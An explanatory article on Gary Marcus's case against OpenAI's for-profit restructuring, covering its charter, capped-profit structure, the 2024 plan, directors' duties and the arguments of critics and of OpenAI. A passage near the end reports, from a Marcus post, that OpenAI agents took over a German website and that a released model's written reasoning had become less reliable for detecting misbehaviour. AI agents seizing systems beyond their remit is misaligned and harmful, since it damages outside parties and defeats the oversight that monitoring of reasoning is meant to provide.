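# Gary Marcus's objection to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

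## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the 2024 plan to change it

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Since 2019 a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controls, has done most of OpenAI's work. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn that subsidiary into a more conventional company, which the nonprofit would no longer control.

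Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University and persistent critic of the AI industry, objected that OpenAI's 2024 restructuring plan broke the promises that had brought it donations, staff and tax exemption. Most of those promises are in OpenAI's own documents, starting with its founding papers.

### The founding terms

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before it announced itself to the public. It later attached the certificate to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's registry of charities. Under the certificate, the corporation exists only for charitable or educational purposes. Its specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public", and it is "not organized for the private gain of any person". The certificate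 irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to those purposes. No income or assets may go to a director, an officer or any other private person. If the corporation dissolves, any assets left after paying its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use.

The better-known wording of OpenAI's charitable purpose (the aim to which the law holds a nonprofit) comes from its amended articles of April 2020. They state the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

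A nonprofit of this kind has no shareholders. Under the bylaws filed with the certificate, OpenAI's directors were also its only members, and only they could elect or remove directors.

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that researchers free of financial obligations could concentrate on doing good, and that a nonprofit could build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". The founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, also had Google in mind, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the restructuring from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, quotes a May 2015 email in which Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit, while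 the people working on it got pay like a startup's. Two years later he said, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

Charitable status brought OpenAI donations and tax relief. The founding backers pledged $1 billion, though OpenAI later put the cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised OpenAI as a tax-exempt charity in November 2016. According to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI had told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the public was central to its mission, and that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likens the arrangement to a contract with California and Delaware, in which OpenAI committed to a specific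 mission in return for the benefits of nonprofit status.

### The Charter and the capped-profit company

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. OpenAI also feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, contains no such promise,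 only an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts". Euronews (2026) compared the two texts and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed. They put the cost of building AGI at around $10 billion. They therefore created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners mainly supply money. As OpenAI (2019) explained, the nonprofit became the general partner and so kept control, while investors and employees became limited partners. Most of the staff, about 100 people at the time, moved to the partnership. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

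Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts.

OpenAI also capped investors' returns at an agreed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first round of investors. Fortune (2019) reported the same figure and added that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft was not part of the first round. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, whose return would be capped at $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all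 of it. The cap therefore took effect only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, as its founders thought AGI would make it. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so those investors together could receive a little over $10 billion before the nonprofit's claim began.

The terms of later caps are less clear. The post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that OpenAI negotiated them investor by investor, and that Altman described the cap in 2021 as in the "single digits". It also cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap would double in just under four years.

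Altman presented the whole arrangement as a safeguard when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists Marcus as a witness at the same hearing. OpenAI's structure, Altman told the senators in his written testimony, ensured that it stayed focused on its long-term mission, and he gave five provisions:

1. The principal entity was the nonprofit, a public charity.
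2. The for-profit operations were subject to profit caps and sat in a subsidiary that the nonprofit fully controlled.
3. Directors had to use their powers to further the nonprofit's mission, and its principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.
4. A majority of the board was independent, and independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.
5. Binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept all the value left over.

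Not for Private Gain also cites Altman's assurance that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, likewise excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

On 17 November 2023, six months after the hearing, the board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

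### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, in which it argued that it needed far more capital and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. The plan had these terms:

- The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit, and OpenAI's mission would be the stated benefit.
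- The PBC would issue ordinary shares, and it would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business".
- The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing subsidiary for shares in the PBC, at a value that independent financial advisers would determine.
- The nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff and pursue charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

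Others described OpenAI's plan as ending the nonprofit's control, and the division of work suggests the same, though OpenAI did not say so explicitly. Tong reported for Reuters in April 2025, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, that OpenAI wanted to remove the nonprofit board as its controlling power in exchange for a valuable equity stake. The Delaware Department of Justice (2025) likewise wrote in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* that the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business.

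Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have survived as a shareholder and grant-maker, probably a very rich one, but lost the power to direct the business. This is easy to get wrong because much of the coverage described OpenAI as "becoming" a for-profit. Ghaffary (2024), *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, used that shorthand in its headline, but the article described a more conventional corporation "alongside a nonprofit arm". Even the Delaware Department of Justice, in the same statement, referred to news of a plan to convert the nonprofit into a PBC. Altman rejected this description at another Senate hearing in May 2025, saying, "We never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything" (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*, 2025). The December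 text supports him on that narrow point.

As of April 2025, according to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI had not said publicly whether the PBC would keep any form of profit cap, have a majority of independent directors or honour the Charter's promise to stop and assist. It also had not explained who would own AGI. In May 2025, OpenAI withdrew the plan's central term, the end of nonprofit control.

### What directors owe, and who can hold them to it

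Moving control from a nonprofit board to the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes the directors' duties. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. They may consider investors' wishes only where doing so serves that purpose.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must instead balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute sets no weights for these interests. Suppose tests of a new model reveal an unresolved danger, but the model would sell very well. A nonprofit board must ask whether releasing it serves the charitable purpose,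 and lost revenue matters only to the extent that the money would have served that purpose. A PBC board must weigh the shareholders' loss in its own right. It could satisfy the statute by either releasing the model or holding it back, as long as the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

OpenAI had chosen not to use the PBC form in 2019. Not for Private Gain quotes Brockman explaining that year that OpenAI needed to write its own rules: a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit.

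Enforcement differs at least as much as the duty does. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC's directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's April 2025 valuation of $300 billion, that would be about $6 billion in shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million can be enough. The nonprofit could have sued if its stake passed the threshold. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but the statute requires it to send the report only to its shareholders.

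A charity has no shareholders to sue it, and its beneficiaries are usually too many or too scattered to act for themselves, so a public official acts for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice says are "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. California's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there. State law gives that office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. Any charity that holds assets or does business in the state must register with the office, as OpenAI did in August 2017.

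Either official could therefore go to court if the plan betrayed the charitable purpose. Musk, who was himself suing OpenAI over the restructuring, asked California to join him. Tong reported that the state refused in April 2025 because it did not see how his lawsuit served the public interest and thought he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. By then California was already working with Delaware, whose attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. Her office hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and coordinated with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. The review ran for over a year, until both states reached agreements with OpenAI on a revised plan in October 2025.

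## Marcus's case against the restructuring, and the April 2025 open letter

Marcus was criticising OpenAI's commercial turn more than a year before the December 2024 plan. At first he complained that OpenAI had drifted from its founding promises. When a conversion seemed likely, he asked what OpenAI should pay for it, and in 2026, with the restructuring complete, he wanted it undone. His distrust of Altman grew throughout.

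### The broken promise

In early March 2024, days after Musk first sued OpenAI, Marcus published *The Irony and the Agony of Elon Musk's Lawsuit against OpenAI*. He compared OpenAI's homepage at the time with its 2015 certificate of incorporation, the 2015 description on its website, and a tax filing from November 2023. In the tax filing, OpenAI still described its mission as building AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The homepage no longer included that phrase or mentioned the nonprofit or open source (publishing software for anyone to use and modify).

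Marcus thought Musk's lawyers might reasonably argue that these changes showed "a kind of consciousness of guilt". A homepage seems too weak to support that, since a company can rewrite one without altering its legal duties, and Marcus acknowledged that OpenAI was still legally a nonprofit. The open-source promise was also weaker than he implied. Under the certificate, OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left it plenty of room to decide when that was. The tax filing is better evidence, because OpenAI was still telling the government that it felt no need to generate a return when it had outside investors and a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft.

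Marcus's larger charge was that OpenAI had broken its promises to California, Musk and the world. "Humanity has now taken a back seat to money", he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to return to its original mission. He was objecting to how OpenAI behaved while the nonprofit still had full legal control of the business, months before anyone proposed to end that control.

### The price of leaving

By late September 2024, the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control. Marcus responded with a short post about what OpenAI should give up in return. He wrote that the nonprofit pledge had given OpenAI tax protection and "brought in stellar staff", many of whom had since left. If OpenAI could now switch for free, he argued, others would "exploit nonprofit rules infinitely". He pointed to a proposal from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, which in his summary wanted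 at least 20% of the business and the opening of OpenAI's code. The proposal appears in a letter of 30 September 2024, so his post probably dates from that day or soon after.

In that letter, addressed to California's attorney general, Public Citizen (2024) started from the control premium, the extra sum a buyer pays for the power to run a company. It put the normal premium at 20 to 30% of a company's value. OpenAI was then reportedly raising money at a $150 billion valuation, so the premium would be $30 billion to $45 billion. Public Citizen treated $30 billion as the minimum for control alone. It argued that the nonprofit should also receive the value of any shares it held, plus compensation if OpenAI abolished the profit cap. It also argued that the premium should probably exceed the normal range, because the new controllers would be free to pursue profit with a business that had existed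 to benefit humanity.

Marcus's phrase "20% of the business" makes the minimum premium sound like the whole payment. His remark about opening the code is also imprecise. Public Citizen wanted OpenAI to fund an independent expert board that would define AGI and decide when OpenAI had built it. After that, OpenAI would have to license the technology for free to California and the US government, which could pass it on to users who guaranteed its safe use. Public Citizen also saw a strong argument for transferring the technology to California outright.

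A 20% charge may not deter imitators, which was Marcus's reason for wanting a price of this kind. It works better as compensation to the charity. Thirty billion dollars is more than 200 times the cash donated to OpenAI, but the other shareholders would still keep 80% of the company. Although much of that would reflect capital they had invested, founders who expected to build something as valuable could still start as a charity, collect the donations and the goodwill, and come out ahead after paying.

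In *OpenAI's slow-motion train wreck*, written the same month, Marcus also called the $150 billion valuation "absolutely insane" for a company with a $5 billion operating loss and a long list of departed leaders. He can hold both views if the nonprofit is paid in shares, because the size of a 20% stake doesn't depend on the valuation. A demand for $30 billion in cash would be harder to reconcile with his scepticism.

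In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. According to *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI for $100 Billion?*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, nobody can simply buy a nonprofit, so the offer presumably covered its control of the business and its claim to profits above the caps. Altman refused at once and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion.

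Marcus saw Musk's bid as a way to make the restructuring more expensive. People had speculated that the nonprofit would get about $40 billion. If OpenAI now offered that much, he reasoned, either attorney general could object that it was no longer fair market value and block the deal. He concluded that Musk had "more than doubled the cost" of the company's freedom, at little cost to himself. OpenAI also had limited time, because its latest investors had put in $6.6 billion on condition that it restructure within two years.

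The arithmetic is right, since $97.4 billion is about 2.4 times $40 billion, but the result depends heavily on the starting figure. The estimates of around $40 billion were made when OpenAI was worth about half the $300 billion it was discussing with investors by February.

| Sum | Where it came from | Share of $150 billion | Share of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Public Citizen's minimum for control | 20% | 10% |
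| $37.5 billion | OpenAI's reported plan in October 2024 | 25% | 12.5% |
| $40 billion | The figure Marcus used | 27% | 13% |
| $97.4 billion | Musk's bid | 65% | 32% |

If OpenAI had kept to the 25% reported in October, the nonprofit's share of a $300 billion company would have been worth $75 billion, and Musk's bid would have exceeded it by only 30%. But Obsolete also cites a *Financial Times* report from late January that the nonprofit might receive only about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's bid.

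Marcus described the difference as more than $50 billion that Altman could hardly afford to spend. He also mentioned that the payment would dilute other shareholders' stakes. This second account is more accurate, because OpenAI planned to pay in shares.

It is less clear whether the bid was good evidence of fair value. Marcus himself thought OpenAI would never accept it, and Fortune (2025) asked whether it had ever been serious. An offer is weak evidence of what anyone would pay if the bidder expects it to be refused. But Musk's group promised to match any higher bid, and the nonprofit's directors would have had to explain to two attorneys general why they were taking less.

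### Distrust of Altman

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Marcus's first concern was the board's weakness. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman*, reported his reaction while Altman's return was still being negotiated. Marcus wrote that a board "with no financial interest was supposed to look out for humanity", and that employees and investors began working to push it out as soon as it threatened their money. "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog", he concluded. He left open whether the board had been right about Altman. In summer 2023, Altman had told Bloomberg that no one person should be trusted with OpenAI and that the board's ability to fire him was important.

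By August 2024 Marcus was writing about Altman's trustworthiness, in an essay for the *Guardian*. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* appeared soon afterwards. An extract, Marcus (2024), *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, criticizes Altman's answer to a senator who asked about his finances at the May 2023 Senate hearing. Altman, who was under oath, replied, "I have no equity in OpenAI", and added that he did the job because he loved it. He did not mention that he owned stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, which owned stock in OpenAI, or that he owned OpenAI's venture capital fund. Marcus guessed that Altman's indirect stake through Y Combinator was worth tens of millions of dollars.

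Altman's answer was true of his direct holdings, and tens of millions of dollars is small compared with the $86 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in early 2024. This is modest evidence about the restructuring, but it matters somewhat that he gave the answer at the hearing where he offered OpenAI's structure as a reason for confidence in the company.

Two years later Marcus's tone was much harsher. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, published on 4 September, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI "simply cannot be trusted". He had urged calm after an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because it happened during testing with some safeguards switched off. Two newer events changed his mind. OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra although its own data showed that the model's written reasoning had become less reliable for detecting misbehaviour. And, according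 to a journalist's post from only hours earlier, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and company officials had kept quiet about it for weeks.

He asked Congress to investigate and suggested receivership as a model, in which an outsider runs a troubled company until its main problems are fixed. He added that he would not trust OpenAI until it replaced Altman and Brockman. Five days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he extended his complaint to the other leading laboratories, most of which never promised to be nonprofits.

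The distrust matters to the restructuring because a PBC's directors have so much discretion that much depends on who they are. It also makes nonprofit control seem less likely to be enough, because the nonprofit's board used its power to remove Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out.

### The April 2025 letter

Marcus is not among the published signatories of *Not for Private Gain*, the April 2025 letter to the two attorneys general, though he signed a different letter that August. The April signatories include ten former OpenAI employees, among them Page Hedley, Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Aaronson. They also include three Nobel laureates (the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton) and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Lucian Bebchuk.

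Their argument begins from the difference between building AGI and making sure that it benefits humanity. Only the second is OpenAI's charitable purpose. A table in Not for Private Gain lists six safeguards for that purpose and what the December plan would do to each:

| Safeguard | Under the existing structure | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
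| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Rumoured no |
| A commitment to a majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
| The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Unknown |

The first two losses follow from moving control to a PBC. The other four are less certain, because OpenAI could have written a profit cap or an independent board into the new company's terms. For those four, the signatories relied on press reports and on OpenAI's silence. But they also argued that the new company could later drop any such promise unless an enforceable duty backed it.

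The signatories argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control. Under California case law, a charity must use contributions for the purpose for which it received them, however worthy the alternative. They argued that a rich foundation for health, education and science would do good but would not fulfill the nonprofit's purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and that the nonprofit could not use its new money to buy back comparable influence over AGI. They cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop the charitable trust behind the Hershey chocolate company from selling its controlling interest. The court found that even a control premium would not be adequate. The ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California, and the signatories offered it only as instructive.

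The signatories compared OpenAI to an imaginary nonprofit in 1943 whose mission was the safe and beneficial development of nuclear technology. It controls the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and sells that control to a business to fund other good causes. The comparison works well against the plan to spend the proceeds on health and education, but it is a less reliable measure of what control of OpenAI was worth. The Manhattan Project had no American rival, whereas the signatories acknowledged that OpenAI was not the only American organisation at the frontier of AI. Controlling one of several leading laboratories gives a charity some influence over how AGI arrives, but much less than controlling the only one would.

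Others had already argued that control had no price. According to Obsolete, the advocacy group Encode called control over AGI a "priceless" charitable asset in a December 2024 court brief, drawing on OpenAI's own prediction that money might lose its value after AGI. Two of Encode's staff later signed the letter. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who also later signed, had said in October 2024 that control could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money" if AGI came within five years.

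OpenAI's main public reason for the change was that it needed conventional shares to compete for investors and staff. The signatories accepted that competitive strength might help the mission indirectly, but argued that this would justify the plan only if humanity were better off with OpenAI reaching AGI first. They doubted that it would be, given OpenAI's record. The company had reportedly hurried safety tests to meet a release date, and had failed to deliver the 20% of its computing power it had promised to a safety team. The signatories also argued that OpenAI's legal duty to humanity set it apart from its competitors, and that the plan would remove that duty.

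The signatories did not think blocking the plan would be enough, since the existing safeguards had not stopped management from proposing it. They asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had compromised the board's decision, and to ensure that the board had its own staff, budget and expertise, a majority of directors with no financial interest in the business, and regular information about conduct that might conflict with the mission.

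### A fair price or no sale

The demands Marcus had taken from Public Citizen were different. The Markup (2025) reported that after the events of November 2023, Public Citizen repeatedly argued that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit and should lose that status and become an ordinary business. Public Citizen wanted whoever took control to pay a premium to an entirely separate charity. It cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary. The state intervened, and more than $3.2 billion went to health foundations.

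In a later letter, *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, Public Citizen ruled out OpenAI's own nonprofit as the recipient of the payments. It said the same people could not represent both the charity and the business in negotiating a price, and that it was "untenable" to expect the nonprofit to act independently afterwards.

If OpenAI had agreed to pay $100 billion to an independent foundation, Public Citizen might well have accepted, given suitable terms for AGI, but the signatories of the April letter would have had to refuse. Local charities were closer to Public Citizen. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED in *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that his side did not oppose conversion and wanted the assets "properly accounted for". When the April letter appeared, Fortune contrasted it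 with the call for fair market value that a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had made two weeks earlier.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could make the nonprofit's board do its job. Public Citizen concluded from OpenAI's conduct that the charity's control was already worthless in practice, so the public should at least get the money. The April signatories conceded in a footnote that their list of OpenAI's failings might suggest that the structure did not work. They answered that an attorney general can enforce a legal commitment for as long as it exists. The failed dismissal of 2023 supports Public Citizen's view. But a repaired board would have a say in whether OpenAI released a dangerous model, while a separate charity that received the money would not.

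The two positions overlap on price. The signatories complained that the plan exchanged the nonprofit's existing economic interest for shares and put no value on its control. Someone who opposes any sale can still object to a price of zero.

In both of his posts on price, Marcus took a conversion as likely and asked what it should cost, without calling it desirable. In the second, he described Public Citizen as "publicly urging such a conversion". Before those posts, in March 2024, he had wanted OpenAI to return to its mission. He took a similar position in April 2026, as Musk's lawsuit went to trial, writing in *Three thoughts on the Musk-OpenAI lawsuit* that the world would be better off if the move to for-profit "was unwound". He no longer asked for a percentage, but he still argued that OpenAI had broken a promise that had brought it recruits, money, reputation and tax exemption. That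 argument holds however far away AGI is, whereas the case that the asset is priceless weakens considerably if AGI is remote.

Marcus had come to trust Musk less. In March 2024 he granted that Musk had "complicated motives" but described the lawsuit as a matter of honour, and he exchanged friendly messages with Musk about the original mission. By April 2026 he trusted neither side. Musk's own AI company stood to gain if OpenAI lost, and Marcus called Musk's motives suspect even though Musk had promised any proceeds to OpenAI's nonprofit. Marcus still thought Musk had a point, but worried that Musk was making the trial too much about himself. He predicted that Musk would lose if the trial became a referendum on Musk.

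## OpenAI's defence and the critics' answers

OpenAI explained its reasons for restructuring in its December 2024 post, in its filings in Musk's lawsuit, and in two letters of May 2025, one from Altman to employees and one from its lawyers to California's attorney general. It defended two changes together. The first would give investors and staff ordinary shares instead of capped profits. The second, which OpenAI dropped from the plan in May 2025, would end the nonprofit's control. Most of OpenAI's arguments support the first change much better than the second.

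### Capital

Besides the $137 million in cash, OpenAI received computing credits and discounts as donations: $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. These donations were far too small once OpenAI concluded that progress depended on computing power. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers' letter to California, the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. The lawyers also put the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions of dollars, which is hard to believe, since the funds OpenAI lists as raised by 2020 total about $1.3 billion.

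Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's costs had risen sharply. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that building AGI would cost $10 billion. In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman wrote that offering the company's services to all of humanity would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions (OpenAI, 2025). Sales could not cover this. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited projections of $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024 and a loss of about $5 billion.

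Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company missed the two-year deadline attached to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* adds that OpenAI would also owe 9% interest.

The next condition, set by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, involved much more money. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a commitment of up to $40 billion, including $10 billion that SoftBank hoped to pass on to co-investors. The first $10 billion was due in April 2025. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances. Otherwise it would be only $10 billion, so half of the total depended on the restructuring.

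The critics answered that none of this explained why the nonprofit had to lose control. Not for Private Gain quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said investors had insisted that it "simplify its capital structure", which is a demand about shares and profit caps. SoftBank's terms support the critics on this point. Its condition was that OpenAI carry out a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall", the order in which a company's backers receive its profits. SoftBank set no published condition about who controlled OpenAI.

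Later events also favour the critics. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and investors still funded it. Altman said that SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment (The Decoder, 2025). SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), and two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion. Investors may have been content partly because the nonprofit's control was weaker than before, but OpenAI evidently did not need to abolish that control to raise the money.

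OpenAI's leaders had also agreed to these deadlines, and they accepted the first before publishing any plan. The April signatories wanted the attorneys general to find out whether the board had approved investments on such terms and, if so, what it knew at the time.

### Competition

OpenAI could offer researchers and investors only a capped claim on profits, which was harder to understand and value than the ordinary shares its rivals could offer. The rivals were also spending heavily. In their letter, OpenAI's lawyers cited Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, Google's commitment of $75 billion, and more than $12 billion that Musk had raised for his company xAI. Altman added that profit caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

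This argument has some merit, because competition tends to hold profits down. But if competition kept profits low enough, the caps would rarely take effect and investors would have little reason to object to them. Investors' insistence on removing the caps suggests that they hoped to earn more than the caps allowed, which is plausible for later investors, whose caps were much lower than the original 100 times their investment.

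The April signatories replied that the structure was supposed to put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. They also expected OpenAI to invoke China, because the company had told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. They wrote that if the goal was an American lead, OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government.

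The proposal seems far-fetched in practice, because OpenAI would still need money until it found a partner, and its investors would fight the transfer. But the signatories were right that an argument for an American lead doesn't by itself show that OpenAI should be the one leading.

### A richer charity

OpenAI promised in December 2024 that the nonprofit would become "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". Under the old terms, the nonprofit could expect its largest returns only after investors had received theirs, perhaps not until OpenAI built AGI. The restructuring gave it shares, which had value immediately. In *Built to benefit everyone*, published when the restructuring closed in October 2025, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, some 950 times the cash that donors had given. The nonprofit initially committed $25 billion to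 health research and technical work on reducing AI's risks.

The April signatories answered that the nonprofit already owned the interest it would exchange for these shares, and would get nothing for giving up control. That interest included its claim on everything above the caps and a capped stake it had received in 2019 for the assets it transferred to the subsidiary. Not for Private Gain also pointed out that the nonprofit could already make grants, so it did not need to give up control to do charitable work.

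The nonprofit probably does better with shares than with its old claim if OpenAI becomes a very successful but otherwise normal company. But the old claim could have been worth much more if OpenAI builds AGI and earns far more than the caps.

Transformer reported that experts disagreed about whether anyone had to pay the charity for losing control. Michael Labriola, a lawyer it interviewed, thought removing the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. If so, paying the charity nothing would have given investors something valuable for free. OpenAI later answered that the nonprofit was keeping control, so there was nothing to pay for.

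A large endowment may also draw attention away from the company itself. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

### The same mission

OpenAI's most ambitious argument is that leading the field is part of its charitable work. The PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, and OpenAI had written in its 2018 Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Its lawyers warned that if OpenAI fell behind, a few powerful people and companies with no charitable mission might control AGI.

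Altman's defence was more optimistic. He wrote that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought only a trusted few should have AI. He now wanted to give everyone powerful tools and let people use them to benefit one another. More than 500 million people were using ChatGPT by then. On this view, a popular product is a large part of the public benefit, and commercial success rarely conflicts with the mission.

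The critics replied that two organisations can share a mission statement but have very different duties to pursue it. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the mission against profit. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, noted that legal scholars could find no case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its public benefit.

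Brockman himself distinguished building AGI from the mission in 2019, saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's lawyers blurred this distinction in May 2025 when they described the mission in one passage as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity", although the articles of incorporation say "ensure". Staying ahead is nearly the same as fulfilling a mission to develop AGI, but it is only a means of ensuring a good outcome, and under that wording OpenAI has to show that staying ahead works.

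### The letter of 15 May 2025

The lawyers' letter was a reply to a petition that the coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders had sent to Attorney General Rob Bonta on 9 April. They mainly argued that the coalition had its facts wrong. The nonprofit would keep control, they said, so there would be no conversion, sale or change of control to value. They said the coalition was also wrong to state that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. But as Lovely pointed out, that was the publicly understood plan when the coalition wrote its petition. OpenAI abandoned the plan 26 days later.

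Three of the lawyers' arguments do not depend on the revision:

- OpenAI had not diverted charitable assets. These consisted mainly of the nonprofit's financial stakes in the subsidiary, and the nonprofit had received fair value, based on an independent valuation, for what it transferred in 2019.
- A charity may own a business that enriches other people. The lawyers compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser.
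- The health-care conversions of the 1990s were poor precedents, because the authorities had relied on statutes that did not apply to OpenAI. This also weakens Public Citizen's comparison with Blue Cross.

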